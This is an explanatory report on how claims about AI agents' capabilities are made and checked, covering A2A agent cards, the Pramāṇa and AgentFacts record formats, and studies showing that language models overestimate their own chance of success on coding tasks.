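# AI capability claims: an agent's own word versus independent testing

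## Capability claims and who can vouch for them

AI agents are software systems, most of them based on a language model, that plan and carry out tasks by calling tools, using websites or handing work to other programs. Some companies now let their agents pass work to agents run by other companies, and they need some reason to believe that the other agent can do the work. A capability claim is a statement that a given agent can do a given kind of task to a given standard under stated conditions. The agent, or the company speaking for it, can vouch for the claim, which is called self-attestation. In third-party probing, someone independent of both chooses test tasks, called probes, runs the agent on them and scores the results.

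Suppose a retailer's nightly billing job fails because of a bug in the code that serves live customers. An orchestrator, a program that divides work among agents, finds a repair agent that the retailer has never used. The agent's public profile lists the skill "fix code", but a bad patch could charge customers twice. The orchestrator can hand over the code and let the agent's patch go live, hold the job for a human engineer, or keep looking.

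The repair agent's provider is the firm that builds and runs it. The relying party is whoever must decide whether to act on the claim, which here is the orchestrator and, behind it, the retailer. An outside evaluator is a tester with no stake in the agent or the provider, and nobody has called one in yet. The attester is whoever makes or signs the claim, currently the provider. An evaluator who tested the agent and signed the result would also be an attester.

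### How the claim reaches the orchestrator

The orchestrator could have found the profile through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different makers discover one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. Google launched it in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it, and the first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026.

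In A2A the profile is an agent card, a structured text file that the provider publishes at a fixed address on its website. Version 1.0 defines 14 fields for the card and requires eight of them, as Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales explain in *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a study of card security. The provider makes its capability claims in the skills field, which gives each skill an identifier, a name, a free-text description, and sometimes tags and sample requests. The orchestrator fetches the card and feeds its text to a language model, which picks an agent without human review. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

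The card also has a field confusingly named "capabilities", which covers protocol features such as whether the agent can stream partial results. An orchestrator can check one of these features by trying it once, but it has no comparable way to check a claim that the agent can "fix code".

The related Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The repair agent might receive the billing job over A2A and then use MCP to open files and run tests. MCP tools also come with self-descriptions. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found no binding guidance in A2A on how far to trust a card, beyond checking that it has the right format.

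### The four parts of a claim

The card's claim that the repair agent can "fix code" is too vague to test. The agent might fix a mistyped variable in a short script but fail on a timing fault that shows up once in ten thousand runs of a huge payments system. Neither result would contradict the card, because it doesn't say which code the agent can fix, how well or with what help. A test can count for or against a claim only if the claim specifies the agent version, the task type, the standard and the conditions.

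An agent's version is hard to specify because an agent is more than its language model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts memory and supporting software as parts of the agent, and adds that two running copies can behave differently because they serve different users. A useful version label therefore covers the model, its instructions and its tools. The card has a mandatory version field, but the provider decides what to write there, and the underlying model may change anyway. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), which proposes a format for checkable records of what agents claim, notes that companies hosting language models sometimes update them without announcing it.

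Task type means the class of problem, which should be narrow enough that success on one problem is some guide to success on the next. The standard specifies what counts as a success and how often the agent must achieve it, which people often forget to separate. Conditions are the resources available to the agent, including time, access and human help.

With invented details, the repair agent's claim might read: "Version 2.3, with a command line and a test runner, repairs bugs confined to a single function in Python web services. In at least 80 of 100 attempts, the failing test passes afterwards and no other test breaks. The agent has the full code, thirty minutes per bug, no internet access and no human hints." An evaluator could test this claim and show it to be false. The orchestrator could also see that the claim, even if true, would not apply to the billing bug if that bug involves three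 services at once.

Agent cards have no field for a success rate, a pass criterion or a test record, even though Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a reference page for an earlier version of the format, says clients "should have confidence" that the agent can reliably perform any skill on its card. In the second part of *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) lists the lack of defined meanings for skills as a gap in version 1.0, so that matching a task to an agent still depends on a model's judgement or on a routing table that each company writes for itself.

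### Identity, permission and willingness

Version 1.0 cards can carry digital signatures, but a signature does not verify a card's capability claims. To sign a card, the provider computes its hash and combines the hash with a secret key. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file, and changing even one comma changes the string. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The same data can appear with different spacing or in a different order, which would change the hash, so the signer and checker first convert the card to a single agreed form using the rules in the IETF's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (2020).

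If the repair agent's card passes this check, the orchestrator knows that nobody has altered the text since the key holder signed it. As Ghumare stresses, the retailer must decide separately whether the key belongs to a firm it wants to deal with. Neither step shows how well the agent works with code, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues observe that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent does. The retailer gains a name to hold responsible, which is useful but will not stop the double charge.

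Permission is also different from capability. The retailer may bar a competent agent from its production code, or give an incompetent one full access by mistake. Chan and colleagues list an agent's capabilities and its authorized level of autonomy as separate things that a certificate might cover. An evaluator can confuse the two. If she forgets to give the repair agent access to the test suite and then records a failure, the result reflects the agent's permissions rather than its capability.

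An agent that is able and allowed to do a job may still decline it, perhaps because its provider has told it to stay away from payment systems. A2A has labels for some of these differences. A task can end as "failed" or "rejected", or pause as "authorisation required" when the agent needs a credential or a human's approval. These labels help, but software on the agent's side sets them, including "completed", so the orchestrator still has to check whether the bug is gone.

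### A provider's card and a model's answer

Self-attestation comes in two very different forms, neither of them independent. The first is the card, which people at the provider write, or at least approve, before any particular job comes up. Every reader gets the same text, the provider can sign it, and it stays the same until someone edits it. In the second, the orchestrator sends the repair agent the failing billing code and asks whether it can fix the bug. The model generates a reply for that job, and the reply might differ if the orchestrator reworded the question or asked it twice.

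An agent's card and its model's own answer about what it can do may be wrong for different reasons. The card may be out of date, or the provider may have inflated it to win work. The model's answer depends on how well the model can predict its own success, a separate skill that the provider may never have tested. Either source can therefore be accurate when the other is wrong. A2A currently relies mostly on cards, but the Linux Foundation's project page for the standard lists a planned method for asking an agent at runtime about skills its card doesn't cover.

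### Was anything measured, and who measured it?

People often treat "self-reported" as if it meant "untested" and "independent" as if it meant "tested". Whether anyone measured the ability is one question and who did so is another, and any combination of answers can occur. For the repair agent they look like this:

| Who vouches | Nobody ran the agent | Someone ran the agent and scored it |
|---|---|---|
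| The agent or its provider | Bare assertion: the card lists "fix code" | Provider's own test: the firm tries the agent on 200 old bugs from its own projects and publishes the pass rate |
| An outsider | Endorsement without a test: an online directory reads the card and awards a "trusted" badge | Outside test: an evaluator picks 200 bugs that the provider has never seen, runs the agent and scores the patches |

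Kadaboina calls an agent's own attestation weak grounding and a capability probed by a third party strong grounding. These two cases, at the top left and bottom right of this table, differ both in who vouches for the capability and in whether it was tested, so the ranking doesn't show where the other two cells rank.

A provider's own test is a real measurement, and the provider knows better than anyone how to set its agent up properly. But it also chooses the bugs and decides whether to publish. Since the relying party has only the provider's word that the test took place, the result still counts as self-attestation. A precise figure does not help much by itself, because it may come from a careful trial or have no basis at all. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a live card that advertised "94.7% accuracy", and their rule-based checker flagged it as an unsupported precision claim.

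Outside endorsement without testing has a poor record in at least one older market. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but Chan and colleagues recount that it often made no checks. They also cite work by Edelman (2009), who found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is known as adverse selection, because the seal appealed most to sites that needed to appear more trustworthy than they were. Website privacy differs from code repair, so the case shows how a badge can fail but is little evidence of how often this will happen with agents.

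An honest review of an agent's card may still not test what the agent can do. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two annotators read 310 live agent cards, and the final labels were benign for 282 of them. The annotators judged only the text and never ran an agent, so a repair agent that could not repair anything might well have received the same label. For the billing bug, a pass rate from the provider is better evidence than such a label, if the provider really ran the test.

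An outside body might sign a credential (a statement about an agent that others can check) that repeats the provider's own pass rate, without rerunning any tests. The measurement then still comes from the provider, even though the attester is independent. A result counts as third-party probing only if someone other than the provider chose the tasks, ran them and scored them, so a relying party should ask who did each.

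The relying party can also check the claim itself. Chan and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a client that does not know how reliable a software agent is in general can still run checks on the code the agent delivers. The orchestrator could apply the patch to a copy of the billing system and run the retailer's tests there. The results would show very little about the agent's ability to fix other bugs, but they might be enough for tonight's job if the tests would catch a double charge.

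### Why anyone relies on self-attestation

A provider writes an agent's card once, and any number of orchestrators can read it with a web request. An orchestrator that needs a failing billing job fixed tonight can read the card immediately. An outside test of a bug-fixing agent needs suitable bugs, a safe copy of a system to run them in, and someone to score the patches. Somebody has to pay for all of this again when the provider ships a new version.

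An evaluator has to know that an agent offers code repair before testing it on bugs, and under A2A the natural place to learn this is the agent's own declaration, called its agent card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has agents work together "based on declared capabilities" without revealing their plans or tools to each other. There is no standard registry of agents, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had to probe 36.1 million internet domains to collect 310 valid cards. Even with so few agents, an orchestrator that ignored the cards would have to try hundreds of them on each new kind of task, including agents built for unrelated work such as translation or travel planning.

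An orchestrator can use a card to rule out agents even when the card exaggerates. A provider that wants work has little reason to omit a skill its agent has, so an orchestrator looking for a coding agent loses little by skipping every agent whose card doesn't mention code.

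## How a record shows what a claim rests on

After the orchestrator rules out every agent that doesn't list code, it still has to assess the ones that do. Suppose the repair agent is one of them, and an outside evaluator has tested it on 100 bugs and posted the result online. The orchestrator receives both the agent's skill entry, "fix code", and its test score, 84 out of 100, as text. Kadaboina points out that an A2A message is a text payload and an MCP tool result is a block of content, and that neither standard has a field for the evidence behind a statement. The orchestrator's language model can only infer from the wording which statement comes from a test, and a provider can word its card to sound like a test report.

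Pramāṇa, which Kadaboina published in May 2026, is meant to supply the missing information. An agent that uses the protocol wraps each important statement in a structured record called a claim attestation. The record identifies the statement's source, so anyone who has the source can check the statement. Agents send the record as an optional extension to A2A or MCP, and software that doesn't recognise the extension can skip it. Kadaboina mainly had in mind lenders, insurers, hospitals and employers, because their regulators may need to reconstruct a decision long after an agent made it. Only a couple of sentences in the paper cover capability claims, but the ranking of weak and strong grounding comes from them.

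### Four types of claim

The protocol sorts claims by how the attester came to know them, and takes its name from the Sanskrit term for a means of valid knowledge. Every record starts with the same five fields: an identifier, the type, the claim itself, the attester's identity and the time of attestation. The remaining fields depend on the type.

| Type | What the claim rests on | Fields it adds | How a verifier checks it |
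|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Direct observation or a structured record | Value, unit, method, address of the source record, uncertainty | Fetches the record and compares the value |
| Inference | Reasoning from earlier claims | Premises, name of the rule or procedure | Applies the rule to the premises again |
| Analogy | Similarity to a known case | Reference case, similarity score (optional) | Computes the similarity again |
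| Citation | A statement by an authoritative source | Address of the source, exact excerpt, time of retrieval | Fetches the source and looks for the excerpt |

In Kadaboina's insurance example, which uses three of these types, an agent has to decide an applicant's price tier. It copies the applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio and claims history from a file (a measurement) and quotes the insurer's pricing rule (a citation). Then it applies the rule to the figures and concludes that the applicant qualifies for "tier 2" pricing (an inference). An examiner can later fetch the file, find the rule and apply it again. If every check succeeds, the examiner knows that the agent followed the rule with the right figures. The checks don't show whether the rule is fair or related to risk, which Kadaboina leaves to the regulator to judge.

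In the billing case, the evaluator's score would be a measurement and a quotation from the card would be a citation, but neither is about tonight's bug. To apply a past score to tonight's job, the orchestrator needs an inference, such as "the agent repairs most single-function bugs, and this is a single-function bug", or an analogy with a similar bug the agent has already fixed. Pramāṇa can store both kinds of reasoning, but its rule for capabilities mentions only citations and measurements. Kadaboina also postpones to a second version any inference that combines measurements from several other agents, which an orchestrator would need to assemble a team.

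### What the check does

The protocol's central function, verify(), takes a claim and its source and returns VERIFIED, REJECTED or UNVERIFIABLE. For measurements and citations, it only fetches the source and compares the claim with it, so anyone who runs it on the same claim and source will get the same outcome. No language model judges the claim at any point. Kadaboina wants to avoid using one model to judge another, because someone would then have to establish how accurate the judge is.

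Inferences are harder to check this way. A rule engine will give the same answer each time, but a developer may use a language model to determine whether the conclusion follows. Hosted models can give different answers to identical questions even at their least random setting, partly because of rounding differences when chips process many requests together. When a model is used, Pramāṇa stores its name, its inputs, its answer and the time. An auditor can repeat the question and see whether the answer changes, but can't count on reproducing it.

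If the record for an analogy contains no similarity score, verify() returns VERIFIED as long as the comparison produced any result. Without a score, a claim that the billing bug resembles one the repair agent fixed last month would come back VERIFIED even if the two bugs had almost nothing in common. Kadaboina acknowledges this and advises regulated users to require a recorded score.

The A2A extension adds three requirements for records that pass between agents:

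- **Reachability.** Every record must carry an address where any recipient can have the claim checked again.
- **Time limit.** The check must finish within a declared number of milliseconds. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim unverifiable, so the billing job doesn't wait indefinitely for a slow server.
- **Offline re-checking.** Every VERIFIED or REJECTED outcome must come with a signature and a hash of the source. An auditor with a saved copy of the source can then confirm, without a network connection, that it matches what the verifier saw.

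The saved copy matters because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. If the evaluator goes out of business and its website disappears, the hash will be useful only to someone who kept the results. The protocol requires the hash but leaves storing the results to its users.

### Two records for the repair agent

According to Kadaboina, an agent's claim about its own capability can be treated as a citation with the agent as the source, while a capability that a third party has probed is a measurement. Here are the two records for the repair agent, with invented values. The last four rows belong to the A2A extension, which also gives each record an identifier for its verification file and the name of the signature method.

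| Field | Self-attestation as a citation | Outside test as a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | repair-001 | repair-002 |
| Type | Citation | Measurement |
| Claim | The repair agent can fix code | Version 2.3 of the repair agent repairs single-function bugs in Python web services |
| Attester | The repair agent | The outside evaluator |
| Time of attestation | 3 June 2026, 21:10 | 20 May 2026, 15:00 |
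| Source address | The agent card on the provider's website | The results file on the evaluator's website |
| Excerpt | "fix code" | None |
| Time of retrieval | 3 June 2026, 21:09 | None |
| Value | None | 84 |
| Unit | None | Bugs repaired, out of 100 |
| Method | None | One attempt per bug, thirty minutes each, no internet and no hints; the failing test must pass and no other test may break |
| Uncertainty | None | 76% to 90% (95% interval) |
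| Hash of the source | Computed from the card | Computed from the results file |
| Signature | Made with the provider's key | Made with the evaluator's key |
| Address for re-checking | A server that the provider runs | A server that the evaluator runs |
| Time limit for the check | 2,000 milliseconds | 2,000 milliseconds |

The measurement is more useful partly because its author has to be specific. "Fix code" can go into a citation as it is, but a number needs a unit and a method. None of these fields is reserved for the agent's version or the test conditions. The evaluator put the version in the claim and the conditions under method, but a careless evaluator could leave out both.

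To check the citation, a verifier fetches the card, computes its hash, compares it with the hash in the record and looks for the words "fix code". VERIFIED means only that the card contained those words, because the verifier doesn't test whether the agent can fix code.

To check the measurement, the verifier fetches the evaluator's results file and looks for 84 in the right place. VERIFIED means that the number in the record matches the number in the file, and nobody reruns the repair agent. If the evaluator's scoring script had accepted patches that didn't work, the file would still contain 84 and the outcome would still be VERIFIED. The orchestrator therefore has to look at the test itself to know how good the result is.

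A REJECTED result is just as easy to misread. Pramāṇa requires a verifier to reject a citation if the source no longer matches its recorded hash. If the provider adds a translation skill to the card, the hash of the whole card changes, so the verifier must reject the quotation of "fix code" even though those words are still there and the agent's ability to repair bugs hasn't changed.

The measurement, by contrast, can go out of date. If the provider replaces the agent's language model in July, the evaluator's file from May will still contain 84, and a new check will still return VERIFIED. None of the three outcomes means "out of date", so the orchestrator has to compare the version in the claim with the version it is about to hire.

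*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) addresses a similar problem for agents that accept another agent's terms of use. An agent that accepted the terms in May may run on a different model in July and interpret a clause differently. Each acceptance record therefore contains a hash of the accepting agent's model name, tools and settings, including its standing instructions. When any of these change, the hash changes, and the other side can require a fresh acceptance.

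An evaluator could put the same kind of hash in a capability record, where it would be more exact than "version 2.3". But the agent reports its own hash, and Kadaboina concedes that the other side cannot verify it. A provider could submit an expensive model for testing, sell a cheaper one and keep reporting the old hash. Even an honest provider would report no change if the company hosting its model updated the model under the same name.

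### When a citation is the better evidence

In the example, the measurement deserves more weight than the citation because someone with no stake in the result ran the agent and scored it. Kadaboina's ranking is right for these two records, though that has little to do with one of them being called a "measurement".

Suppose the provider never tests the repair agent and instead invents a results file in which the agent repairs 97 of 100 bugs. The provider puts the file on its own website and issues a record of type measurement. The hash matches, because the provider computed it from the invented file. The signature is valid, because the provider signed the record. A verifier fetches the file, finds 97 and returns VERIFIED.

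Kadaboina writes that if someone fabricates content at an address they control, the attack is "observable under Pramana but not prevented". The orchestrator can see that the provider is both the attester and the owner of the source if it checks. It may have more trouble if the provider registers a second web address under a name that sounds like a testing laboratory. Pramāṇa assumes that sources are honest and relies on other systems to establish whether they are.

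The protocol makes it possible to detect later tampering. If the provider first published 84 and later wanted to change it to 94, it couldn't alter the signed record or replace the results file without someone noticing the mismatch. But the protocol gives no protection against a result that was false from the beginning.

The ranking can also underrate a record. The repair agent might quote the evaluator's published report: "Version 2.3 repaired 84 of 100 bugs." By Pramāṇa's definitions this is a citation, since it attributes a statement to an authoritative source. VERIFIED means that the evaluator did publish the sentence. The orchestrator should trust this citation more than the provider's invented measurement, but sorting records by type would put the invented 97 above the evaluator's 84.

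Besides the type, a reader needs to know who the attester is and who controls the source. Pramāṇa has fields for the attester's identity and the source's address. But an address doesn't show who owns the website, and the record has no separate fields for who chose the bugs, who ran the agent and who scored the patches.

Kadaboina also sets no numerical weights. The terms "weak" and "strong" appear in the paper's text, but verify() returns VERIFIED for both. An orchestrator that simply counted verified records could easily be misled, because the provider could issue twenty accurate citations of its own card, which would outnumber a single outside test.

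The classical theory behind the typology is stricter about testimony than the protocol is. Kadaboina's four types correspond to the four means of knowledge that the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy accepted: perception, inference, comparison and testimony. The school's founding text, the *Nyāya Sūtra*, defines testimony as the instruction of a reliable person. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary on it, explains that a reliable person knows the matter directly and wants to communicate it as it is, so a hearer doesn't gain knowledge just because someone has said something.

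By that standard, "fix code" is a poor example of testimony. A provider that never tested its agent lacks direct knowledge, and one that wants the job has a reason to exaggerate. Verify() establishes only that the words were in the card, so the orchestrator has to judge the provider's reliability. The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga went further than the Nyāya school and treated testimony as a kind of inference. In his view, the hearer reasons from what someone said and how trustworthy they are, much as the orchestrator must when it reads a card.

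### The missing part: Yathartha

Kadaboina leaves the details of capability claims to another protocol, Yathartha, and lists a separate 2026 preprint for it. According to its subtitle, the preprint is about "jagged intelligence", which means that an agent can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks just as easy. The repair agent, for example, might handle single-function bugs but fail on timing faults. A good capability record would have to list such tasks separately.

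The Pramāṇa paper describes Yathartha only as the protocol that specifies "the capability surface" and covers third-party attestation. It does not define how narrow a task should be, how many probes a claim needs or how long a result stays valid. A developer working from that paper alone would have to decide all three before using the capability rule. *Extension Manifest Convention*, a page on the project's website, lists files that define the data formats of four related protocols, but none for Yathartha.

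### Records that name an issuer

AgentFacts starts with who signed a claim rather than with the claim's source, which is where Pramāṇa starts. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentFacts as part of NANDA, a planned directory for very large numbers of agents. The directory would hold only an entry of up to 120 bytes for each agent, with a link to a longer AgentFacts document. That document describes the agent's abilities, where to reach it and who has certified it.

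The capabilities section of an AgentFacts record can list an agent's declared abilities and its performance on them, "with the option for third-party auditing and certification". A provider can therefore claim that its agent can "fix code" without outside evidence, as on an A2A card, or attach an evaluator's result. Raskar and colleagues present AgentFacts as an extension of the A2A card and say that a provider could embed its existing card in the AgentFacts record.

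The signatures use Verifiable Credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for signed statements that an issuer makes about a subject. In the running example, the evaluator would be the issuer, the repair agent would be the subject, and the statement would be that the agent scored 84. The orchestrator could check the signature and decide whether it trusts the evaluator. Raskar and colleagues also allow the orchestrator to accept credentials only from issuers on an approved list, or to require at least two independent audits.

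The paper argues that credentials and cryptographic signatures ensure that agents "cannot spoof skills". That is true only if the issuer tests the skill before signing. A certifier that signed without testing would repeat TRUSTe's failure with privacy seals. The same condition applies to the certificates that Chan and colleagues propose for agents.

The paper is also unclear about who has to sign. In one passage agents sign their own AgentFacts documents, and in another an authorised issuer must sign them. The format outline lets an agent either get certified through a directory or certify itself. These cases are very different for the orchestrator, so it would have to check who issued each claim rather than treat the whole document as certified.

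*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies might filter agents with this information. Outside firms could add capability ratings, reputation scores and signed certifications, such as a "kid-safe" label for an agent that works with children. Another field would describe an agent's content with flags that are "self-declared or externally-verified". Unless each flag is labelled with its source, a reader can't tell a provider's description from an auditor's finding.

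AgentFacts handles old results better than Pramāṇa does. Each document has a period after which readers should fetch it again, and an issuer can revoke a credential before then. If the provider replaced the repair agent's model in July, the evaluator could withdraw the May result, and an orchestrator that checked the revocation list could avoid relying on it. This works only if the evaluator learns of the change. AgentFacts can also include a hash of the agent's list of software components, which might help reveal such a change.

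Pramāṇa's advantage over Verifiable Credentials is that it links a claim to its evidence. Kadaboina observes that the Verifiable Credentials standard has no operation for checking an agent's claim against a recorded source. A credential might contain only a score and a signature, without showing which bugs the evaluator used. A Pramāṇa measurement must point to a source record, where the orchestrator could look up the individual bugs if the evaluator had published them. The two formats could work together, with a credential establishing who the evaluator is and a Pramāṇa record linking to the results.

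*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, keeps an agent's capabilities and the evidence about it in separate fields. The capabilities are short text labels, ideally from an agreed vocabulary. The second field holds attestation evidence or a link to it, which anyone relying on the agent must validate. The recommended format is a signed token that may be compatible with an IETF standard for reporting the state of a device or program. Such a token could help the orchestrator confirm that the agent is version 2.3, but it would not show whether version 2.3 can repair bugs.

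### How far along the proposals are

Pramāṇa is the work of one independent researcher, Kadaboina. It has a working reference implementation in Python that passes 84 tests. Kadaboina also checked the protocol's rules with a program that tries every sequence of steps within set limits. The program checked for faults such as the system both suppressing a claim and showing it to a user, and it reached 38,563 distinct states without finding a violation. The models it checked were small, with two claims and an audit trail of at most six entries, to keep the number of states manageable.

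These checks are good evidence that the record-keeping rules are consistent with one another, but not that agents with VERIFIED capability records do better work. Testing that would require comparing such records with later performance. Kadaboina's insurance example used in-memory stand-ins instead of real files and rules, and the paper's one experiment was about language models reviewing code. Anumati has so far been shown only in a demonstration where one agent accepts another's terms and then asks it to analyse data.

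Both protocols can use A2A's existing extension mechanism, so neither requires a change to the standard. Other software still has to know what an extension's fields mean, and *Extension Manifest Convention* proposes a common way to publish that information. According to the page, the proposal is experimental and A2A's maintainers have not adopted it.

AgentFacts has 18 authors from MIT, Cisco, Akamai and other organisations. Raskar and colleagues define a document format and report prototypes of the software that directs requests to agents, but they rate their designs for private lookups and rapidly changing addresses as only partly specified. According to Wang and colleagues, the NANDA directory has a web page where people can browse agents and an interface that programs can use to search it.

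## How well agents know their own abilities

If the orchestrator finds no outside test of the repair agent, it can still ask the agent how likely it is to fix the billing bug. Suppose the agent answers "90%" and, unlike many providers, has nothing to gain by exaggerating. Researchers can measure how accurate such answers are by collecting a model's predictions before it attempts the tasks and comparing them with the results.

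### Good rankings and bad probabilities

Imagine that the repair agent gives an estimate for each of 30 bugs before it tries to repair them:

| Bugs | Agent's estimate for each bug | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 95% | 9 |
| 10 medium | 85% | 5 |
| 10 hard | 75% | 1 |

An agent estimates its chance of repairing each of 30 bugs. Its estimates average 85%, but it repairs only 15 of the bugs, or 50%. Its overconfidence, the predicted success rate minus the actual one, is 35 percentage points. It still gives higher estimates to the bugs it is more likely to repair. This ability to separate future successes from failures is called discrimination.

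The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The 15 repaired and 15 unrepaired bugs make 225 such pairs. The repaired bug has the higher estimate in 171 of them, and 43 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore 192.5 / 225, or about 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

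Calibration is the match between estimates and success rates. An agent is well calibrated if it repairs about 85% of the bugs to which it gives 85%. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the estimates into groups, finds the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (tasks in group / all tasks) × |success rate − average estimate|

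The gaps are 5, 35 and 65 points, so the ECE is 35 points, or 0.35. It equals the overconfidence only because every error is in the same direction. If an agent guessed too high on some bugs and too low on others, its overconfidence could be zero while its ECE was large.

An agent that answered "50%" for each of these bugs would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, so its answers would be useless for choosing between them. The repair agent's inflated estimates would be more useful to a retailer with a long queue, which could give the agent the bugs it rated highest and send the rest to engineers. But the retailer couldn't use those estimates to predict how many patches would fail, or assume that an agent answering "90%" was better than another answering "80%", because the second agent might exaggerate less.

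### Predictions made before the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, the researchers showed each model 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked it to estimate its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted the tasks separately.

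Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most still ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable agent gives more accurate estimates.

The second experiment attached money to the predictions. Each model received nine coding contracts in sequence and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. The model saw the result of every contract it accepted, and its prompt included an instruction to learn from earlier failures.

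To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine contracts of these two kinds, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. A model that predicted perfectly would accept half the contracts and average 50 cents per offer. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received a slightly adjusted set. This design leaves out tasks that only some models can solve, where predictions might be harder.

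GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose mainly because it accepted fewer contracts. Its AUROC didn't improve, and its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. No model lost its overconfidence completely, and even after nine contracts they all predicted success more than half the time.

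The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. If success earns a dollar and failure loses a dollar, someone indifferent to risk should accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success. A model that puts its chance at 75% when it is really 40% would therefore accept, expecting to gain an average of 50 cents per contract, but would lose an average of 20 cents because its estimate was too high.

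Barkan and colleagues checked this by looking for a threshold: a stated probability above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They allowed the threshold to vary with the profit the model had made so far, and nearly all decisions fitted. At the threshold p, a model with a profit of w dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

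where u(w) is the value the model appears to place on having w dollars. If u(0) is set to 0 and u(1) to 1, a threshold of 60% at zero profit gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as winning one. Every model was risk averse in this sense. This helps explain why a small drop in a model's stated confidence could lead it to turn down many more contracts.

The models gave the percentage and then the decision in a single reply, so some of the agreement between the two may come from the models fitting their decisions to the numbers they had just written.

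In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as a model learned more about the task. But the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. After submitting their solutions, only four of the ten models were clearly better at telling which tasks they would solve than they had been after the first tool call.

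Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others in that experiment. The first two experiments used models with this reasoning switched off, because otherwise a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before "predicting" the result. They may therefore understate how well a reasoning model can predict its own success when it can reason first.

Barkan and colleagues had no human results on the same tasks. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models, the newest of them GPT-5, with 36 people on broader questions about thinking and self-knowledge. The best model scored slightly above the human averages overall, but most models scored well below them in metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and self-awareness. The test covered matching confidence to correctness, but also other skills, such as listing the facts used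 to solve a problem, so it is only a loose guide to how people would do on the coding tasks.

### Judging a finished patch

An orchestrator could also ask whether the patch works after the repair agent has written it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes across several files. One agent wrote the patch, and a second agent running another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, so the estimate was not strictly a self-assessment. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

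| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All four extend to 0.50 or lower, so the models may have ranked the tasks no better than chance. Each model did slightly better before the work than after it, although it had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but seeing the patch gave no clear benefit.

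Gemini's estimates of its chance of success before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank tasks by likely success. Asking several models would not have helped either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents partway through their tasks to estimate their chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate of 27%. The fall was slightly larger on successful tasks than on failed ones, so stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have cut off many tasks it went on to complete.

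The researchers then told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance. Across the three models, this prompt reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with ordinary review, but all three remained overconfident and the cost per patch roughly doubled.

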